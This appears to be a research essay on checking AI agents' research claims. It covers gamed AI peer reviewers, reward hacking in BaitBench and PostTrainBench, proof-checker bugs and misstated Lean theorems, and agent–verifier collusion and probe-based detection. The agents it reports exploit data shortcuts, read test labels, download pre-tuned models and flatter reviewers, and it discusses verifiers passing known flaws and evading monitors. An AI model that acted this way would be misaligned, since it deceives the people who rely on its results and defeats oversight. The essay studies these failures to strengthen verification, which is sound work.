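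The two questions also concern different outputs, comments and verdicts. King and Worthington compared reviews as advice to authors, and rapidPeer tells its reviewers not to focus on whether a paper suits a particular journal. The AAAI-26 system gave no scores or recommendations, and every paper also had at least two human reviews. Both studies measured how useful the comments were, while the rewriting experiments tried to change the verdict. A reviewer can write accurate criticism and still give the wrong score. Yang and colleagues observed roughly this when harsher criticism accompanied a higher score.

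Leaving out the score removes the easiest signal for an agent to optimise, but the agent could still use another model to judge whether a review had become more favourable, as Yang and colleagues did. Leaving it out also shifts the decision to people who may not rely much on the AI review. Of the AAAI-26 reviewers and committee members who responded, 13.8% said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 55.6% said it had not.

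A reviewer that makes fewer mistakes about what a paper contains should be harder to mislead about it, and none of the rewriting studies tested the model that did so well for King and Worthington, Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest reasoning setting. In Yang and colleagues' results, 87.0% of papers gained a point from Sonnet 4 and 79.8% from Sonnet 4.5, which may be a sign of progress, but two versions are too few to make a trend. The attacks also take so few resources that authors could respond to a better reviewer by searching longer. When Li and colleagues used about 17 times their usual budget on one paper that had not gained significantly, its rating rose by about a further point.

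Turner describes a proposal by King and Worthington in which a journal would publish its official AI review prompt, and authors would revise their paper against it and submit the final AI review with the paper. This could improve most papers, because authors would fix mistakes before anyone else read them. But it would also make every author revise repeatedly against a known verifier. The editor would run a second AI review with a private prompt as a held-out check. That check would be only partial, because Li and colleagues found that abstracts tuned to one prompt or model often scored higher under another as well.

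### Whether people are harder to persuade

Human reviewers face the same difficulty, since an invented table looks the same to them as a real one. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* found that training on human approval can also make wrong answers more convincing to people. Human reviewing is also very inconsistent. Baumann and colleagues cite an experiment at NeurIPS, another large AI conference, in which about half of the accepted papers would have received a different decision from different reviewers.

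They nevertheless argue that people are harder to game as a group, because each reviewer has different expertise and prejudices, and a trick that works on one may not work on another. In contrast, a single rewriting method raised scores from every AI reviewer they tried. Their argument is plausible, but they did not test it by showing rewritten papers to people. Some kinds of persuasion surely work on most human readers too, such as confident claims and a well-placed paragraph on related work, which academics used long before language models.

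AI and human reviewers differ more clearly in how much practice an author can get with them. Li and colleagues' search used about 120 AI reviews of each paper. ICLR 2026 had 75,800 reviews for 19,490 papers, or about four each, so an author would need to submit about thirty papers to get as many reviews from the conference. An agent could therefore persuade human reviewers with general skill, as BadScientist's writer did with AI reviewers, but would find it much harder to learn what a particular panel prefers.

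An agent could weaken that protection by training a model on ICLR's public reviews to imitate a human reviewer, then practising against it. Reviews from an apparently human panel may also be written by AI. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis, based on software that detects AI-written text, that classified 21% of the ICLR 2026 reviews as fully AI-generated.

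## Test harnesses, proof checkers and other fixed checks

Persuasive writing has no effect on a program that compares predictions with an answer key, runs tests or checks a proof. An agent can still exploit such a program, because the program checks only the condition its designers wrote down, and the people relying on the result usually care about something broader. For example, a test suite may show that code gives the expected output on 200 inputs, but the code's users want it to work on their own inputs.

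Let A be the claims a program accepts, C the claims that meet its stated condition, and T the claims that are true in the sense people care about. An accepted claim that is false in that sense either fails the stated condition or meets it and is false anyway, so

P(A and not T) ≤ P(A and not C) + P(C and not T).

Better programming can shrink the first term on the right, which covers faults like the bug in Ray's arithmetic checker. The other term can shrink only with a better condition. It covers hacks like running the programs in Wen and colleagues' coding task, where the server scored the predictions correctly.

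### Shortcuts in the data

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents exploit this gap when they have an honest alternative. It uses three machine-learning tasks, each with 50 numeric features per row. The agent repeatedly edits a solution file to improve its score on a public test set, and a read-only program computes the score. Each public test set contains a shortcut that the held-out set lacks.

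In one task, every row comes from a source, such as a user or a device, and carries that source's identifier. For a row with features x from source e, the value to predict is

y = β·x + b_e + noise,

where b_e is an offset peculiar to the source and unrelated to the features. The same sources appear in the training and public test sets, so an agent can look up a source's past values and recover its offset. The held-out set has new sources, whose offsets nobody could predict. In another task, each public test row has near-copies in the training data with exactly the same target value. In the last, the labels are coin flips, so an honest agent should report that it can't beat 50%.

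Seven agents each attempted 180 runs. In half of the runs, the instructions included a validity rule that warned against leakage, duplicates and overlapping sources. Two language models judged whether each submitted solution was a reward hack.

| Agent | Hacks, no validity rule | Hacks, validity rule | Hacks, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% | 76.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% | 69.4% |
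| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% | 62.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% | 50.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% | 20.8% |
| Average | 60.2% | 54.0% | 57.1% |

Kimi's rate is low mostly because it logged no experiments in more than half of its runs. In the runs where it logged some, its rate was 46.8%.

The overall rate of 57.1% probably overstates the misconduct. Learning each device's offset is good practice if future data will come from the same devices, and the researchers' basic instructions were to get the lowest error without using the test labels, with no mention of new sources. Their sample log included averaging the target by group as an example of something an agent might try, though as a discarded attempt. The judges were also told to count ordinary optimisation of a badly specified score as reward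 hacking. The 54.0% rate under the validity rule is better evidence of misconduct, because the researchers had then stated what they wanted.

Prasad and colleagues also report that six of the seven agents showed awareness of the shortcut in at least 88% of the runs that both judges called hacks. Simply naming the shortcut counted as awareness. DeepSeek V4 Pro presented the shortcut as a successful strategy in 77.9% of these runs and questioned its validity in 1.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned the shortcut's validity in 34.7% but submitted the solution anyway.

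The judges found hacks in 82.5% of decisions on the task with overlapping sources, 72.5% on the one with near-copies and 16.3% on the coin flips. The coin-flip figure leaves out many cases where agents read the forbidden test labels and used them to compare candidate models, because the judges did not count this unless the leak was built into the final solution. Luck matters more on small test sets. With 100 rows of data, the public test set has 20 items, and the best of 20 sets of random guesses will score about 70%. With 100,000 rows, the best of 20 will score less than 51%.

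The gap between public and held-out scores clearly separates the hacks from the other runs. On the two tasks with numeric targets, the median gap in error was 1.005 for runs judged as hacks and 0.012 for the others. The judges saw the held-out scores, so some agreement between the gap and their verdicts is to be expected. The gap was informative only because the researchers knew which shortcut to leave out of the held-out data. If they had held out a random tenth of the rows instead, the same sources would have appeared in both the public and held-out data, and the lookup would have worked on both.

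A scoring program can also correctly measure the accuracy of a model that has already seen the answers. PostTrainBench gives an agent several hours to train a small language model to do well on a benchmark. According to Prasad and colleagues, its creators caught agents training on the test set and downloading models that others had already tuned. In a preliminary experiment, Prasad and colleagues removed the four rules that forbid specific cheats. Claude cheated in four of five runs, and one 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 99.4% on a coding benchmark after two hours. With the rules in place, the best of four runs scored 67.7%, using a larger model and ten hours.

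Asking the agent to log its experiments seemed to help in this setting. It cheated in none of the three runs with a log and two of the three without. The benefit did not hold up in the main study, where the agents kept logs in every condition. Also asking them to assess the validity of each logged experiment made no difference (56.3% hacks with the request and 55.6% without).

### What Lean checks

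In mathematics, the condition a checker tests has the best chance of matching the claim. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Lean is the most popular system among mathematicians for writing such proofs.

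A person or an AI writes a formal statement in Lean and a script for proving it. Lean's front end expands the script into a proof term, which makes every inference explicit. A much smaller program, the kernel, then checks the term against the statement. In Lean's logic, a statement is a type, as "whole number" is a type in an ordinary programming language, and a proof is an object of that type. The kernel therefore checks a proof by confirming that the object has the right type. If any step fails this check, the kernel rejects the whole proof.

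The kernel checks a proof the same way regardless of who wrote it or how, so neither the front end nor the author has to be trustworthy.

When the kernel works correctly, its acceptance means that the formal statement follows from the axioms. Someone relying on the result must still inspect the statement, the definitions it uses, the axioms, and the software around the kernel. The axioms are the easiest to check because Lean can list everything a theorem assumes, including any new axioms the author declared and any use of "sorry", a keyword that makes Lean accept a claim without proof. Most mathematics needs only three standard axioms, including the axiom of choice. Hales cites a 1997 result that translates a close relative of Lean's logic into standard set theory with some additional large infinities, so doubts about the logic itself amount roughly to doubts about set theory.

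### Failures of the checker

The kernel is a program and can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about a simple arithmetic process. Lean's official kernel accepted the argument because it omitted a check on one kind of definition, as de Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. The argument also passed a week-old version of nanoda, a checker written independently by Chris Bailey in another programming language. That version had an unrelated bug that let it accept the part of the argument the official kernel failed to check.

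De Moura, who created Lean, reports that Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the public report of nanoda's bug. Either way, an AI-assisted argument had got past two proof checkers at once because of bugs in both. The developers fixed the kernel an hour after the bug was reported, and nanoda's bug was already fixed in its current version.

The software around the kernel can fail too. In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits showed in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* that a bug in stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1 could make a false proof appear to have been checked.

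Lean's developers responded by making it easier to recheck a proof with several kernels in an isolated environment. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes two new kernels. The first, con-leche, has a formal proof that it can't accept a contradiction, provided the underlying set theory is consistent. Claude wrote both the program and its proof, under close human supervision. The proof doesn't cover bugs in the compiler and other software that con-leche runs on, so the developers also translated con-leche into another language and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. The same compiler bug is unlikely to affect both. If current versions of several kernels accept a proof, it is very unlikely to fail its stated condition.

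### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The largest public test of this system came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, far more than anyone could read.

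The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof as correct. They had asked four questions:

- Does the formal statement express the Riemann hypothesis?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove that statement and not some other one?
- Is the proof valid?

Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. To guard against code that changes the meaning of a familiar name, the community wrote a separate file containing only the statement, and two independent tools confirmed that this statement matched the theorem Alpöge's code proved. Several kernels then accepted the exported proof.

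*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) states that the code was compiled with Lean 4.33.1, a version affected by the bug that Trail of Bits found. A clean compile would therefore have been weak evidence by itself. The exported file contains only the proof and no runnable code, so the separate kernels could check it without being exposed to anything malicious in the source. Con-leche checked it in just over three minutes on 64 processor threads, and nanoda in 28 minutes on 80.

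Rubinstein (2026) ran a separate set of checks at the University of Waterloo, reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. All the files compiled, the theorems depended only on the three standard axioms, and both Lean's kernel and nanoda accepted the proof. Rubinstein and Sutherland each used Claude Code to run their checks. Claude had also found the proof, so relying on their reports alone would be awkward, but Rubinstein published the scripts and many other people repeated the work.

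People still had to read the statement of the Riemann hypothesis. In Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, the two-line statement is that for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. The condition on n excludes the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. A reader has to know that Lean's natural numbers start at 0. If they started at 1, the condition would miss the zero at −2 and the statement would be false. The condition s ≠ 1 is there because the zeta function is infinite at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere.

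A reader also has to trust Mathlib's definition of ζ. Experts had vetted it well before the proof appeared, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described the formal statement the previous year. Neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adjusted the condition to suit the proof.

The release also proves the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of ζ that describe primes in arithmetic progressions. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* points out that the three statements about these functions were written for the release, so they needed a fresh reading. Some of the functions have zeros whose real part is 0. Two of the statements exclude these zeros with a strict inequality, and would have been false with "≤" in place of "<". All the statements together come to only twenty-odd lines.

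On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines. Its theorem statements were identical to the original's, so the kernels could check it from scratch and nobody had to compare the two arguments. In Rubinstein's test, all six kernels accepted it after five hours.

These checks establish that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but they don't show why. Rubinstein has been writing a guide for human readers, with help from several AI systems. The 22 November draft is 265 pages long and reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses, which it leaves to the Lean code.

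### A correct proof of the wrong statement

The same kernels would accept a correct proof of a statement that nobody meant to make. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This version is false because a, b and c can all be 0, although it looks right. Lean would never accept a proof of it, but an agent asked to prove or disprove it could refute it in one line. Lean would rightly accept the refutation, and anyone who read only the theorem's name would conclude that Fermat had been wrong.

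Proof checking catches only some mistakes in translating a theorem into formal code. A mistake that makes a true statement false stops the agent, because no proof exists, but the checker will accept a proof of a statement that a mistake has made easier. For example, restricting n to multiples of 4 in Fermat's Last Theorem leaves a case that Fermat proved himself. An agent that writes its own formal statement and is rewarded whenever the code compiles will tend to keep the mistakes that make its task easier, whether or not it notices them.

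The Riemann hypothesis is unusually easy to state using an existing library. Xena's other examples are harder to state. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. The most intricate definitions are those of the sporadic groups, and the post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked them carefully.

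The author considers the proof by Axiom's system the strongest evidence that the classification is stated correctly. The proof is good evidence that the definitions don't omit a group, because an omission would make the theorem false. It is weaker evidence that they don't include too much, because if the theorem is only that every finite simple group is on the list, a longer list makes it easier to prove.

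The theorem that a proof checker verifies is sometimes not the paper's main claim. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Xena reports that among 290 theorems with such code, the code for about 38 doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, so this isn't deception. But anyone who assumed that a paper's main theorem had been checked because the paper came with Lean code would be wrong about one time in eight.

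In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) object to another inference, that a written proof is valid because its Lean version is. OpenAI had announced a written proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down, along with a Lean version. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean proof does not follow the written one. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve.

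The general result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't rule out translating a particular paper faithfully. If the formal statement is right, a Lean proof establishes the theorem even if it takes a completely different route from the paper's. But it doesn't show that the written argument is correct, so a mathematician who wants to reuse a step from the paper has to check that step separately.

A proof checker also cannot settle whether the Navier–Stokes theorem answers the question people cared about. Howlett writes in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seems eligible for a million-dollar prize only through a controversial loophole. The loophole is presumably that the theorem concerns a fluid driven by an outside force. The official problem allows such a force, but many people want to know what a fluid does without one. People wrote the official problem years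 before any agent worked on it, and its conditions may still have missed what they wanted to know.

### Ordering checks by strength

Ding and colleagues rank the checks available to research agents in eight tiers. Formal verifiers are at the top, followed by executable tests and physical experiments. The bottom three tiers contain human judgment, weak signals and a model's opinion. The ranking is sensible for how reliably each check tests its stated condition, but less useful for judging whether that condition matches the claim.

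| Check | What acceptance establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The formal statement follows from the axioms | The statement may not express the intended theorem |
| Scoring program or tests | The submission did well on these items | The score may come from leakage, luck or a shortcut |
| Physical experiment | The instruments gave this reading | Someone may have misread what the reading means |
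| Human judgment | A reader found the work convincing | The reader may lack time, expertise or the raw data |
| Model opinion | A model found the work convincing | The model may share the agent's errors or respond to style |

In BaitBench, the scoring program measured error correctly, but agents still submitted solutions that failed on new data in more than half of their runs. A physical experiment would rank lower than such a program, but it might have tested the real claim by collecting readings from new devices. Physical checks have difficulties too. Ding and colleagues cite A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that reported making dozens of new inorganic compounds, but critics later questioned how it had identified them.

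The two questions have the same answer when the condition being checked is the whole claim. AlphaTensor, a system that searches for faster ways to multiply matrices, accepts only algebraically valid decompositions, so an accepted method works by definition. Few research agents have a check like that inside their loop. Of the nine systems with closed-loop autonomy in Ding and colleagues' sample, seven re-run their own experiments mechanically, and another relies on its authors' word. The ninth, the only one with an externally validated check, predates language-model agents.

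### Claims with no objective check

Many research claims have no fixed check. No program can certify that an idea is worth pursuing, that a reply answers an objection, or that a safety test would catch a dangerous model. Researchers can recast such questions as measurable tasks, as Wen and colleagues did for weak-to-strong supervision. One of the resulting methods carried over to mathematics, so the approach can produce useful results. But it assumes that the score captures the original question, and the score can't test that assumption.

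The benchmarks that Li and colleagues had their agent build show what such recasting can leave out. Graveyard Bench compares a model's proposals with documented failures, such as medical practices that later trials overturned, to test whether the model can avoid proposing dead ends. A model can do well without having any good ideas, as long as it avoids those that have already failed. Rebuttal Bench tests judgments of whether an author's reply resolves a reviewer's criticism, and it takes its answers from records of real reviews. The scoring may be mechanical, but the check is no more objective than the human opinions behind those answers.

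Li and colleagues also added a fixed check against impossible problems. Before any other model attempted a task, the agent's reference solution had to score at least 90%. Passing shows that some answer can satisfy the grader, but it doesn't show that the grading criteria measure anything useful, because the agent wrote both the criteria and the solution. In one case, a model judge found that supposedly neutral evidence files gave away the answers.

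Human help made the largest difference in deciding what to measure and how. Claude Opus 5 scored 98.0 out of 100 on a benchmark that the agent designed alone, which made it nearly useless for telling strong models apart. On Rebuttal Bench, the same model scored 83.1 when the agent had a one-sentence human brief, and 65.9 when it had a detailed specification and a chosen set of sources. A solver outside the loop scored 81 under the short brief and 39.1 on the last version, so the difficulty was not confined to the models the agent had watched. The unaided result comes from a single run, and Li and colleagues expect stronger models to need less direction.

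## Collusion between an agent and an AI verifier

When no fixed check exists, the verifier is usually a language model, and it may be the same model as the agent. The exploits described so far all depend on the verifier making an error. A capable verifier could also notice a flaw and accept the claim anyway.

A verifier colludes with an agent when it passes a claim it has grounds to reject, because its behaviour and the agent's serve a shared end against the party relying on the check. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, a study of simulated markets, defines collusion more briefly as "secretive cooperation that harms another party". For research claims, it helps to add the condition that the verifier has grounds to reject the claim, because a verifier that never noticed the flaw isn't cooperating with anyone. The shared end doesn't require an agreement, since two copies of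 one model might each tend to pass the other's work without ever exchanging a message.

### Collusion and its look-alikes

Suppose an agent reports that its new method is very accurate, but some of the test data leaked into training, and the verifier passes the claim. This is collusion only if the verifier recognises the leak and passes the claim because it and the agent both aim to get the method adopted. The verifier may instead have missed the leak because the paper hid it. If the paper describes the data openly, the verifier may share the agent's mistaken belief that the overlap is harmless. It may also give the paper too much credit because the paper reads like its own writing.

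The person relying on the verdict gets the same false claim in all four cases, and you can't tell from a record of verdicts which explanation is right. That takes experiments that change one thing at a time.

| Explanation | Does the verifier notice the flaw? | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent fooled the verifier | No | The verifier rejects the claim once it sees the data and code |
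| The verifier shares the agent's mistake | No | It makes the same mistake when it does the work itself, and accepts the claim from any author |
| The verifier favours text like its own | Perhaps | It rejects the claim after someone else rewords it |
| The verifier colludes | Yes | It rejects the identical text when acceptance would no longer serve the shared end |

*LH-DECEPTION* gives a clear example of an agent fooling a verifier rather than colluding with it. In its simulations, one agent carried out a series of tasks while a supervisor agent evaluated the work and tracked how much it trusted the first agent. Across 11 models, deception consistently eroded the supervisor's trust, which a colluding supervisor would have had no reason to lose.

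Agreement between two models is poor evidence of collusion. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) warns that shared training data or similar architectures can make models look coordinated when they are only correlated. A bias towards particular authors isn't enough to establish collusion either. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, cite a study in which a judge's ratings of a research proposal changed when the researchers attributed it to the judge or to a different model. The text stayed the same, so style can't explain the shift, but the judge may have expected better work from some authors. To establish collusion, a researcher would also have to show that the judge had detected a flaw.

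### Tirole's supervisor

The classical account comes from economics. Tirole's working paper *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985; published version 1986) analysed organisations with three levels: a principal, a supervisor and an agent. The supervisor's job is to tell the principal what the agent did. One of Tirole's examples is a manager, a foreman and a worker, and another is the economics profession, a PhD adviser and a PhD student.

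In the main example, a worker makes pieces, some of them faulty. An engineer inspects a sample and reports the number of faults. The principal sees the delivery and the report, but can't base anyone's pay on the true quality.

If the principal can see every payment, honest reports cost very little. The principal pays the engineer a fixed wage, so the engineer gains nothing by lying. The principal also pays the worker less when the engineer reports more faults. The outcome is the same as if the principal had inspected the pieces.

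Hidden payments between the worker and the engineer undo this. The worker loses money when the engineer reports faults, so the worker will pay the engineer to keep quiet, and an engineer on a fixed wage has no reason to refuse. Cutting the engineer's pay after a bad report makes matters worse, because then both want to hide the faults. They can always choose the report that brings in the most money and split the gain. In this example the report becomes worthless, and the principal would do better not to hire an engineer. Tirole notes that this result is extreme. If the principal can later observe something related to quality, the engineer's pay can depend on it.

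The size of the possible bribe determines what an honest report must be worth. Suppose the agent gains G if a flaw goes unreported, and a hidden transfer delivers a fraction k of its value to the supervisor. The largest bribe is then worth kG to the supervisor, so the contract must pay at least kG more for reporting the flaw than for hiding it. If an independent check exposes a hidden flaw with probability a, at a cost L to the supervisor, the bonus R has to satisfy

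R + aL ≥ kG.

With G = 100 and k = 0.5, the bonus must be at least 50. If a check catches one hidden flaw in five and the supervisor loses 100 when that happens, a bonus of 30 is enough. The supervisor must also prove the flaw to get the bonus, since otherwise it could invent one.

Tirole expected most hidden transfers to be favours rather than money. Long relationships make these favours easier to enforce, and he suggests this is one reason organisations hire outside consultants and move civil servants around. The evidence includes a sociologist's study of two French public bodies, where foremen usually sided with their workers and were hard to get information from.

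### What could serve as a bribe between models

An agent can't usually pay its verifier, but training can give the verifier a similar incentive to collude. If developers train the two together and reward both whenever a claim passes, both benefit from every accepted false claim, even though the agent gives the verifier nothing. Agents that repeatedly review one another could also trade favours by passing each other's false claims. A verifier that already shares the agent's aim needs no inducement to collude, and a contract meant to prevent collusion would have to outweigh whatever the verifier gains from that aim.

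The analogy has an important limit. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) points out that a contract is an incentive only if the agent's policy can act on it. Promising a bonus or a bribe to a model with fixed weights changes nothing unless the model learns of the promise and responds to it. Some models do respond to incentives. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) concludes from earlier experiments that contracts, social framing and whether others can observe the model all affect its behaviour. In one of those experiments, models acting as employers preferred enforceable incentive contracts to arrangements based on trust.

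The argument that collusion threatens research checks depends on four premises. The verifier must recognise the agent's work or a signal from it. The agent and the verifier must have something to gain from colluding, or share a disposition. The verifier must be able to see the flaw in the work, and its approval of the flawed work must go undetected.

### Whether models recognise and favour their own work

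The best-known evidence that models recognise their own outputs comes from Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), who tested three models on summaries. According to *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), the models recognised and favoured their own outputs, and stronger recognition went with a stronger preference. Fine-tuning increased both. These findings were a good reason to worry about using one model as both writer and judge.

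Later work has made the finding look weaker. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that early measurements confused preference with quality. If a model's answers are always better than those of a much weaker rival, it may be right to choose its own every time. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reviews several other results. Two studies found no consistent self-recognition across ten models. Another found that judges give higher scores to text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. Models may therefore prefer their own writing because it is familiar. Rewriting both answers in the same style cut self-preference by a third to a half.

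Żatuchin also reanalysed an experiment in which five models each described products, research papers and films. The same five models then chose between each of these descriptions and one by a human. If y_ij is how often model j chose the text by model i, the analysis fits

y_ij = μ + a_i + b_j + γ[i = j] + error.

Here μ is a baseline, a_i is how appealing model i's text is to all judges, and b_j is judge j's general preference for model-written text. γ is the extra preference a model has for its own text, and it applies only when i and j are the same model. The estimate of γ was +0.013 for products, −0.010 for paper abstracts and +0.054 for films. The pooled estimate was +0.019, with a 95% interval from −0.008 to 0.046, so the data are consistent with no extra preference.

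The models did all strongly prefer model-written text, choosing GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time. This preference could help any AI-written paper, but it wouldn't make a verifier favor copies of itself over other models. The models are old, and the experiment could reliably detect only a pooled preference of about 3.4 percentage points or more. Choosing the more attractive description is also a different task from deciding whether a claim is true.

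### A newer test, and why its answer key matters

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, tested the idea in a setting closer to research. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning and had AI systems review them. Three judge models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, then decided whether each review had found each error. For eight of the reviewing systems, one judge came from the same company as the reviewer. The researchers compared that judge's detection count with the average of the other two:

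Δ = r_same − (r_other1 + r_other2)/2,

where each r is the share of planted errors that a judge credited the review with finding. Favouritism would make Δ positive. On astrophysics it ranged from −3.95 to +1.41 percentage points, with an average of −1.37. On machine learning it ranged from −1.94 to +1.94, with an average of −0.17. So the judges did not give extra credit to reviews by their own model family.

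However, each judge received a record of the planted error and only had to look for it in the review. All three agreed at the first attempt in 93.5% of cases, which left little room for bias to affect the result. If favouritism had swayed a tenth of the remaining 6.5%, it would have moved the average by only 0.65 points, about the margin of error on the machine-learning papers.

Zubeldia and colleagues partly addressed this by looking at split decisions. If judges favoured reviewers related to them, then when only one judge thought a review had found the error, that judge should be the one related to the reviewer more than a third of the time. This happened in 16.9% of such cases on astrophysics and 24.3% on machine learning. The result is further evidence against favouritism, though the judges still had the answer key.

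The judges agreed much less when they had no answer key. When pairs of judges were asked whether a general criticism of an unaltered paper was valid, their verdicts correlated at only 0.32 to 0.58, compared with 0.90 to 0.93 for the planted errors. These judgements leave far more room for taste, and the test of same-family favouritism did not cover them. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) draws a similar distinction between open-ended tasks, on which it studies self-preference, and verifiable tasks such as mathematics, which were the main focus of a large study from about the same time. A verifier deciding whether an experiment supports a broad conclusion is usually making an open-ended judgement.

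The evidence for recognition by style is therefore weak, but a verifier could also learn or guess from its instructions that it is the same model as the agent. Developers often use one model in both roles, as Li and colleagues did in their benchmark loop.

### Whether they have anything to gain

Models cooperate against others when the task gives them a shared profit. In *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, models acted as sellers in simulated auctions, and another model rated each game from 0 to 10 for signs of illegal collusion. The share of games scoring 7 or more ranged from 19% with Grok 3 Beta to 75% with Grok 4. These are 2025 models and the ratings came from a single model, but the sellers had a clear motive to collude because higher prices benefited all of them.

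A research verifier usually has no such stake. It might still be generally disposed to help other AI systems, but the best available test is evidence against this. Leysen and colleagues took 150 submissions to ICLR 2027 and changed only the statement of how the authors had used AI. All six AI reviewers gave lower average ratings when the statement said that AI had done all the work than when it said the authors had used none. Three of them also gave significantly lower ratings when it described an AI research agent working under the authors' review. The test doesn't rule out a narrower loyalty, because the papers had no known flaws and the reviewers were not told that a copy of themselves had written them.

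### Whether the verifier can see the flaw

A verifier can collude only over flaws it notices. In Zubeldia and colleagues' tests, detection depended heavily on the model and its instructions. GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions found 81.1% of the errors planted in machine-learning papers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro with a one-sentence prompt found 11.1%. The best systems found over half of even the subtle errors. Capable verifiers can therefore often notice a flaw, at least when it is a specific error in the text, such as a wrong number or a misquoted source.

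They also miss many, and this affects how to interpret an accepted false claim. Let d be the share of flaws that a verifier notices and c the share of noticed flaws that it passes through collusion. If it rejects the other flaws it notices, collusion accounts for

dc / ((1 − d) + dc)

of the flawed claims it accepts. Suppose c is 5%. For a verifier that notices 12% of flaws, collusion explains under 1% of its false acceptances. The figure rises to 13% if it notices 75%, and to 83% if it notices 99%. With current detection rates, an honest miss is usually the better explanation. Collusion would become relatively more important as verifiers improve, even if it happened no more often.

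### Whether it would go undetected

In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) studied how well people could detect collusion from a model's internal activity. In most of their tests, a committee of three to eight agents debated two options and then voted. Some agents were privately instructed to push the option the evidence did not support. Earlier researchers had trained probes (small classifiers that read internal activity) and reported near-perfect detection of colluding groups.

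In those tests, every colluder had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction rather than the collusion. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instruction and refused it. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the published type of probe scored 0.46 at telling colluders from refusers. Their own best probe scored 1.00, but this fell to 0.61 when they removed the instruction from the text the model was processing.

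In another test, agents with identical instructions could choose whether to collude. A probe trained on those choices scored 0.73 with the instruction removed, so the agents' internal activity carries some information about the decision. On the committee task, the best version of the probe caught only 45% of attempts at a 1% false alarm rate. Reading the public discussion often wouldn't have helped, because in 57% of attempts no colluder argued for the chosen option before the vote.

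Warning agents that someone will monitor their behaviour or thoughts doesn't seem to reduce collusion much. In the market experiments of *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), these warnings generally reduced collusion only slightly. In one condition, agents warned that their thoughts would be monitored colluded significantly more.

This premise is plausible for a verdict taken alone, but other people can test a research claim directly, which they can't do with a committee vote. A verifier can hide its reasons for passing a false result, but it can't make the experiment work, so the false result goes undetected only until someone repeats the experiment.

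### Reviewers that name a flaw and still accept

Some AI reviewers appear to meet half of the definition of collusion. In *BadScientist*, for example, some reviewers raised integrity concerns that were grounds to reject a paper, but still gave it an accepting score. Nothing suggests that they did this to serve a goal they shared with the writer. A simpler explanation is that a model's written criticism only loosely affects its rating.

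General leniency can produce the same pattern. In Leysen and colleagues' study, three of the six reviewers rated 96% to 99% of the papers as weak accept or better when the authors reported no AI use. A reviewer that accepts almost everything will accept many papers whose faults it has listed, whoever wrote them. A case for collusion would need evidence that the reviewer forgives a flaw in the agent's work but penalises it when the same work comes from another source.

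### Teams that stop checking

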